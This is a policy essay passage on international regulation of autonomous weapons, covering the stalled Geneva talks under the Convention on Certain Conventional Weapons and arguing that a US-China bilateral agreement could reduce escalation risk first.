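Garcia finds in *AI in military decision-making* that measures to build confidence between states remain underdeveloped. Kempkey and colleagues write that norms can erode faster than diplomats write them. Each time a state uses an autonomous weapon in a small war and nobody objects, other states have more reason to consider such use normal.

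### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have made the most progress towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, which they have discussed in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In a UN General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto, 156 states voted in 2025 for a resolution that listed miscalculation, escalation and an arms race among the dangers of these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument on these weapons.

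Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible text but left open whether it would bind states, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members now negotiate rules on human control and accountability, but their proposal failed.

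Members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The experts may still recommend a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that this possibility was "still open".

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Other major powers were split. China, like Iran, was at least open to a new protocol, while Britain, France, Germany and Japan were among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, according to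 Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian.

The talks focus more on protecting civilians and assigning responsibility for unlawful killings than on the risk of misreading a rival. A rule that people must control each attack would still help reduce that risk, because a government whose drone had fired could no longer excuse the attack by saying that no human was involved. It would have to admit either that it had ordered the attack or that it had broken the rule.

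Some observers want supporters to write a treaty outside the convention, where no single state could block them. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither treaty. Garcia sees the same difficulty with moving the talks to the General Assembly, which could act by a two-thirds majority but might not win over the major military powers. A treaty without them could discourage other countries from buying autonomous weapons, but it would not help the most heavily armed rivals understand each other.

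### The case for starting with two

States' failure in Geneva to agree on binding rules supports the view that the United States and China should reach a deal first. If each state had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, two states would both accept it 98 per cent of the time, but 128 states would all accept it only 28 per cent of the time. Larger groups also have to satisfy more national interests, which usually makes the text vaguer.

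The most advanced AI is also concentrated in the two countries. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. If the main fear is a rush to build AGI, an agreement between the two countries could cover most of the danger for some years.

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out much of the military AI already in use. RSIS's *We Need to Prevent a Global AI Arms Race Now* (2023), a commentary from a Singaporean research school, points out that AI needs no reactors or enrichment plants. A team can develop it in an ordinary office, and armed groups can copy the results. Turkey and Iran became major drone exporters without leading in AI research, and a state can adapt a model released by others.

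RSIS considered cooperation between Washington and Beijing improbable and looked to international bodies to put pressure on them. But bilateral talks have achieved more over the past three years. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, while multilateral talks have produced no binding rules. Despite international pressure, the United States no longer supports even the non-binding texts it once did.

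Agreements between two rivals can also spread to other countries. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, Britain and several other NATO countries made similar agreements with Moscow in the 1980s and early 1990s. In 2014, the United States, China and 19 other Pacific countries adopted a common, voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea.

Other countries may refuse to follow an agreement between the United States and China. More than 100 countries eventually joined the 1963 test-ban treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated, but France and China rejected it and kept testing in the atmosphere. A bilateral deal might also give both countries an excuse to avoid wider rules. Antena 3 reports that American diplomats in Geneva mentioned Presidents Trump and Xi's discussion of human control while hesitating over a binding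 treaty.

The better argument for starting with two countries is that a war between the United States and China would probably do more damage than a war between any other pair counted, except the United States and Russia. Reducing that risk first is reasonable if the agreement also deals with the ways other countries could bring the risk back. Washington and Beijing could promise to consult each other before acting on an incident involving an ally, and apply their rules for drones to every ship and aircraft the drones meet. A Philippine crew would then have the same protection as an American one, even if 128 governments had not yet agreed.
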